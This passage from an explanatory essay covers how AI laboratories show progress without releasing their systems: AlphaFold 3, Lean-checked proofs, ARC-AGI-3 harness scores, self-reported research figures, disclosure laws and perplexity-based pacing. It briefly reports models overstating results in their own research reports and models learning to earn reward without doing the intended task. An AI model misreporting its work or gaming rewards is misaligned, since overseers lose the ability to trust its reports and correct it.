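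There are good reasons to withhold details of encryption weaknesses for a while. A fix for a browser flaw can reach most users within days, whereas replacing an encryption method means changing software, bank cards, chips and equipment all over the world, often over many years. Early publication could give attackers a long time to exploit a weakness. But if open models really trail closed models by only four to seven months, someone else could find the same weakness with a model anyone can download, long before the repairs are finished.

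The NSA also has conflicting jobs. It protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so a weakness known only to the United States could be useful to it. In the 1970s, IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. The secret lasted well over a decade, but the academic researchers who published their own discovery of it around 1990 were working without AI systems to help.

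Shafi Goldwasser, one of the cryptographers who had proved that a developer can hide faults in a model, argued for careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She opposed slowing the research because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her position separates two decisions that the NSA's reported request would combine. A laboratory can delay publishing an attack until people have begun to replace the cipher, while letting many more cryptographers work on the replacement. Those cryptographers would still need to know which ciphers to replace, and an attacker would learn where to look from that alone.

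## How laboratories show progress without publishing the system

In May 2024, biologists objected to the secrecy around AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs had described the program in *Nature* without publishing its code or weights. DeepMind had released AlphaFold 2's code in 2021, and biologists had built a great deal on it.

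### AlphaFold 3

Ten scientists wrote to the journal to complain. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues pointed to the many new methods researchers had developed from AlphaFold 2's open code. More than 1,000 scientists eventually signed the protest, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*.

DeepMind instead offered a free website for non-commercial use of AlphaFold 3. The website limited which small molecules people could try, although small-molecule predictions were a large part of what was new. *Nature* said it had weighed the risks to biosecurity and pointed out that the paper came with pseudocode, which describes a program step by step but can't be run on a computer. The scientists replied that turning this into working code would take months, as Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reported.

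DeepMind's own explanation was more commercial. *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, a *Nature* news story reprinted by Human Progress, reports that the company wanted to balance researchers' access against its business interests, because Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold3 to look for drugs. DeepMind soon relented and promised a release within six months.

Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code on 11 November 2024, as promised, but with conditions. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights, after filling in a form and waiting two or three days for approval, according to Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*. The code was for running the model, as Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia* notes, so a laboratory could test AlphaFold 3 but not repeat its training.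 Only non-commercial organisations could use the model's predictions, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use*, so chemists at drug companies were hardly better off than in May.

By then Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery had released models of a similar design. Well-funded teams could evidently build such a model from the published description, so withholding the code delayed university laboratories more than competitors.

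A laboratory can convince sceptics without publishing its system if someone else sets the test and withholds the answers. DeepMind did this with AlphaFold 2 in 2020 at CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that other scientists have worked out but not yet published. The results convinced much of the field more than half a year before DeepMind released the code. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* contrasted this with AlphaFold 3, complaining that no third party had verified the newer system's results.

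### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians can check a proof without a hidden answer sheet because the proof contains everything they need. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check a proof one logical step at a time. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI used Lean to certify a result about the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies.

Since 1965 the standard method has needed about *N* log *N* operations for a signal of *N* samples. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that OpenAI's result gives the true minimum in the usual theoretical model, where each operation forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. Apart from constant factors and arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm, the minimum is

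*N* × √(log *N*)

For a million samples, log *N* is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the saving could be at most four- or fivefold. Real programs will hardly change, because the model doesn't include data movement. But the theorem settles a question that had been open for decades.

Within a day, a blogger called Ikesan had rebuilt the formal proof on an Apple computer, which took about four hours. The proof had no gaps or added assumptions. When Ikesan changed the statement's square root to a cube root, the checker rejected it. None of this required access to OpenAI's model or trust in the company.

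But a Lean file doesn't record which model found the proof, how many attempts failed, what the work cost or how much people helped. It can't even show that a machine found the proof. A single theorem could in principle be the work of a gifted mathematician whose role was kept secret, as some people suspected of EURISKO's results. That explanation is much harder to believe for the 722 papers OpenAI published on 6 October, which covered 372 open problems across most areas of mathematics.

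Readers also have to make sure that the computer checked the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false. It states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed but reject any attempted proof. The more worrying mistake is a statement that is true but weaker than the paper's claim.

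About 290 of OpenAI's October results came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved more. Checking can also take a lot of memory. Xena's author ran out of it trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and had to borrow a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory from Anthropic.

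The checks were still useful. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the October papers because of a sign error, and none of them had a Lean proof. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes the company's warning that some results without a Lean proof "could have issues".

### Failed attempts, cost and human help

A sceptic who accepts every theorem may still wonder how often the model fails. In August 2026, after OpenAI published solutions to ten problems, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the company had spent less than $2,000 on each but hadn't said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. The announcement did say that people had used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, according to a passage the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

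In October, OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 in the release were 9.3% of the total. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 234 problems, 6% of those attempted. The paper calls this insanely impressive but points out that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%.

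The failures also change the price. In OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. If each failure used as much, the cost per published problem was really

3 × 4,000 / 372 ≈ 32 hours

That is still very cheap for a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve. But some results may have cost much more than the average. OpenAI said that one of the most important, about the Riemann zeta function, hadn't come from its standard procedure.

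OpenAI released these details partly because mathematicians had asked for them. *Nature*'s editors could have refused to publish AlphaFold 3 without its code, but OpenAI released its results directly, without a journal that could set conditions. An advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton surveyed mathematicians and received over 600 replies. In its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group asks laboratories to name the model and publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also asks them to explain how they chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

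This is a good list for judging progress, and it doesn't include source code or weights. OpenAI followed it only in part. It published reasoning summaries for ten results, and Leech and colleagues found prompts for the same ten.

The group also asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on private models altogether. OpenAI refused, saying that these tests helped it develop tools for science and that it was working to release the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that some mathematicians doubted they could build on the proofs without the system that produced them. Their complaint about how mathematics should work is fair, since a correct proof may not show readers where the idea came from. But it is no reason to think the model is weaker than the theorems suggest.

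### Benchmarks run by outsiders

An independent benchmark provides some of the information that a proof leaves out, because the tester chooses the problems and counts the failures. The non-profit ARC Prize runs one called ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize keeps some of them private.

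In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the private games and got two very different results, published in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Best score | Cost of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Only the notes it chooses to write | 62.7% | about $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, plus a summary when the record gets too long | 99.9% | about $19,000 |

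Astra's weights were the same in both setups. Under the standard harness, Astra kept only its notes from one move to the next. This setup treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. The other setup is closer to what OpenAI's customers use.

OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. It argued that its models learn during training to rely on private reasoning that stays in the conversation, so discarding that reasoning handicaps them. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair.

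Both are reasonable ways to run the test. People don't lose their memory between moves, so the 99.9% score seems the better measure of what the whole product can do. But ARC Prize can't read the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves, so its staff verified the score without seeing everything that produced it.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for declaring an "AGI era" based on the higher figure. ARC Prize called Astra's performance a major milestone but said it wasn't calling the model AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Astra met part of that standard, using fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. But the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which many real-life situations lack.

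GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's verified scores of 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one. The gap between the two setups had shrunk from 37 points to 30. No later model can beat 100%, so only the standard setup can still show improvement.

ARC Prize needs access to a model to test it, and the company decides when to grant that access. Outsiders can therefore learn little from ARC Prize's results about whatever OpenAI is still running privately.

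### Companies' figures about themselves

For models that outsiders can't use, the main evidence of progress is what companies report about their own work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If the estimate is right, it matters more to forecasts of AGI than almost any benchmark, because AI that speeds up AI research could make all other advances come sooner.

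The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and deciding who "led" a piece of joint work is difficult even for people. When Lenat gave EURISKO 40% of the credit for winning a war game, he was at least describing a single project he knew well. The trend is more believable than the level. If the ratings overstated Claude's share by a factor of two in both months, its real share rose from under 0.5% to 13%, still a more than 26-fold increase. But if the overstatement grew between those months, the trend is unreliable too.

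Anthropic also has mixed motives, because a high figure impresses investors and supports its warnings about AI but may attract regulators. Outsiders would learn more from a sample of the projects with their ratings, so they could dispute particular cases.

Epoch AI set a much narrower test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to come up with something as good as a training method that people had recently invented and the models hadn't seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports, which is a reason for caution about any estimate in which models assess research.

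These findings are compatible with Anthropic's. Most research consists of running experiments, fixing code and following up fairly obvious ideas, and a model could lead a quarter of that without being able to invent an important new method. Anthropic's staff may also have been using better models than the public had. Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better without fully solving the task, but their training data already included the human method. A test like this stops working once the answer is in the training data, so Epoch AI will keep needing new, unpublished inventions.

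### What the law makes companies disclose

Legislators have begun to require some disclosure, as large majorities in polls wanted. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and later amended to resemble California's law, was written to take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

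| Rule | What the public gets | What only officials get | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company's safety framework, and a report on each new model with a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk | Reports of serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and summaries of the risks from using models inside the company | Not required |
| RAISE Act | The company's safety framework | Reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
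| EU code of practice | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where these are needed to deal with systemic risk | The full frameworks and model reports, reports of serious incidents, and technical documents on request | Not required by the code |

SB 53's provision on internal use relates most directly to the suspicion that laboratories are hiding something. A company may run its strongest model for months before selling it, and California's Office of Emergency Services now receives regular summaries of the catastrophic risks that this internal use could create. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so the public doesn't see them.

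Officials have good reason to keep some of this private. Criminals could learn a method from a detailed incident report, and the 2013 racing model suggested that teams often take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. But people who distrust AI companies now have to trust the officials too, and assume that a state emergency office can tell a good risk assessment from a bad one.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This gives published claims some legal weight that a blog post used to lack, though the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company of OpenAI's size. Companies can black out trade secrets and security details if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

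The European Union comes closest to letting anyone demand the source code. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if the company's documents don't show whether it complies, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may request access through the programming interface or by other technical means, "including source code". Its enforcement powers began in August 2026. Its experts could use this access for a white-box audit, which finds more than querying the model alone, but what they saw would stay confidential.

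All three sets of rules are about danger, so a company could comply fully without saying how close it was to AGI, although its safety tests would give a careful reader some idea of what its models could do.

### The panel that was to verify AGI

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Under an earlier agreement, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights wouldn't extend to technology after that point. OpenAI could therefore have ended Microsoft's access to its later technology by declaring AGI.

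A good deal of money depended on the panel's verdict. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Both companies would have had reason to argue their case hard before people who could examine private evidence. The panel was therefore a more promising way than a press release to satisfy sceptics without publishing anything.

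The companies didn't say who would sit on the panel, what the experts could examine or which definition they would apply. OpenAI's Charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Information had reported in 2024 that the two companies privately used a different test, in which AGI meant a system capable of earning about $100 billion in profits. That test is easier to check than the Charter's definition, but it might include a very profitable chatbot and exclude a highly capable one that made no profit.

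In April 2026 the companies changed their agreement again, so that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of its technological progress. That removed the main purpose of the panel, which isn't known to have ruled on anything. Five months later OpenAI proclaimed an AGI era, relying on a number from a set of games whose makers declined to call the result AGI.

### Measuring progress in order to slow it

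By the end of 2026, the heads of the laboratories had another reason to want measurements of progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

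David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, since a leading company can afford inspectors more easily than a new one. But permanent evaluators would also see unreleased models and failed projects that Anthropic could otherwise keep private.

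A rule about "much stronger" models needs a way to measure strength. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and that the idea came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

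Suppose that a passage has *N* words and that the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the word that actually came at position *i*. Its perplexity is

exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing at random among four words. One that always gives it 1/2 has a lower, and therefore better, perplexity of 2.

Laboratories already calculate something very close to perplexity during training, and they could report it for an agreed set of texts without revealing their code or weights. This would also avoid arguments about harnesses. However, perplexity is a strange way to compare AI with people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) that even small models of the GPT-3 generation predicted text better than people did. Those models were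 far less capable than people at most work, so an AI's lead over humans in perplexity doesn't imply a lead in anything else.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. ARC Prize's tests illustrate the problem. Changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9% without changing the model's weights, so its perplexity would have been the same in both runs.

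Kaplan also thought the measure would be easy to game. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25. Its developer could add a step that halves this probability to 0.4 and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of other words. The reported perplexity would double to 2.5, making the model look much weaker, but its first choice would still be the same word.

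Finally, he objected that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. This can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models kept improving. Encouraging this training is also risky, because models sometimes learn to earn the reward without doing what their designers wanted.

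Anthropic produced its own figures, and outsiders cannot tell from a perplexity score whether a developer has adjusted it. An inspector would need to test the finished system, including its harness, and compare it with the model that produced the score. The evaluators Amodei wanted to place inside laboratories could do that if companies had to show them every model in use.
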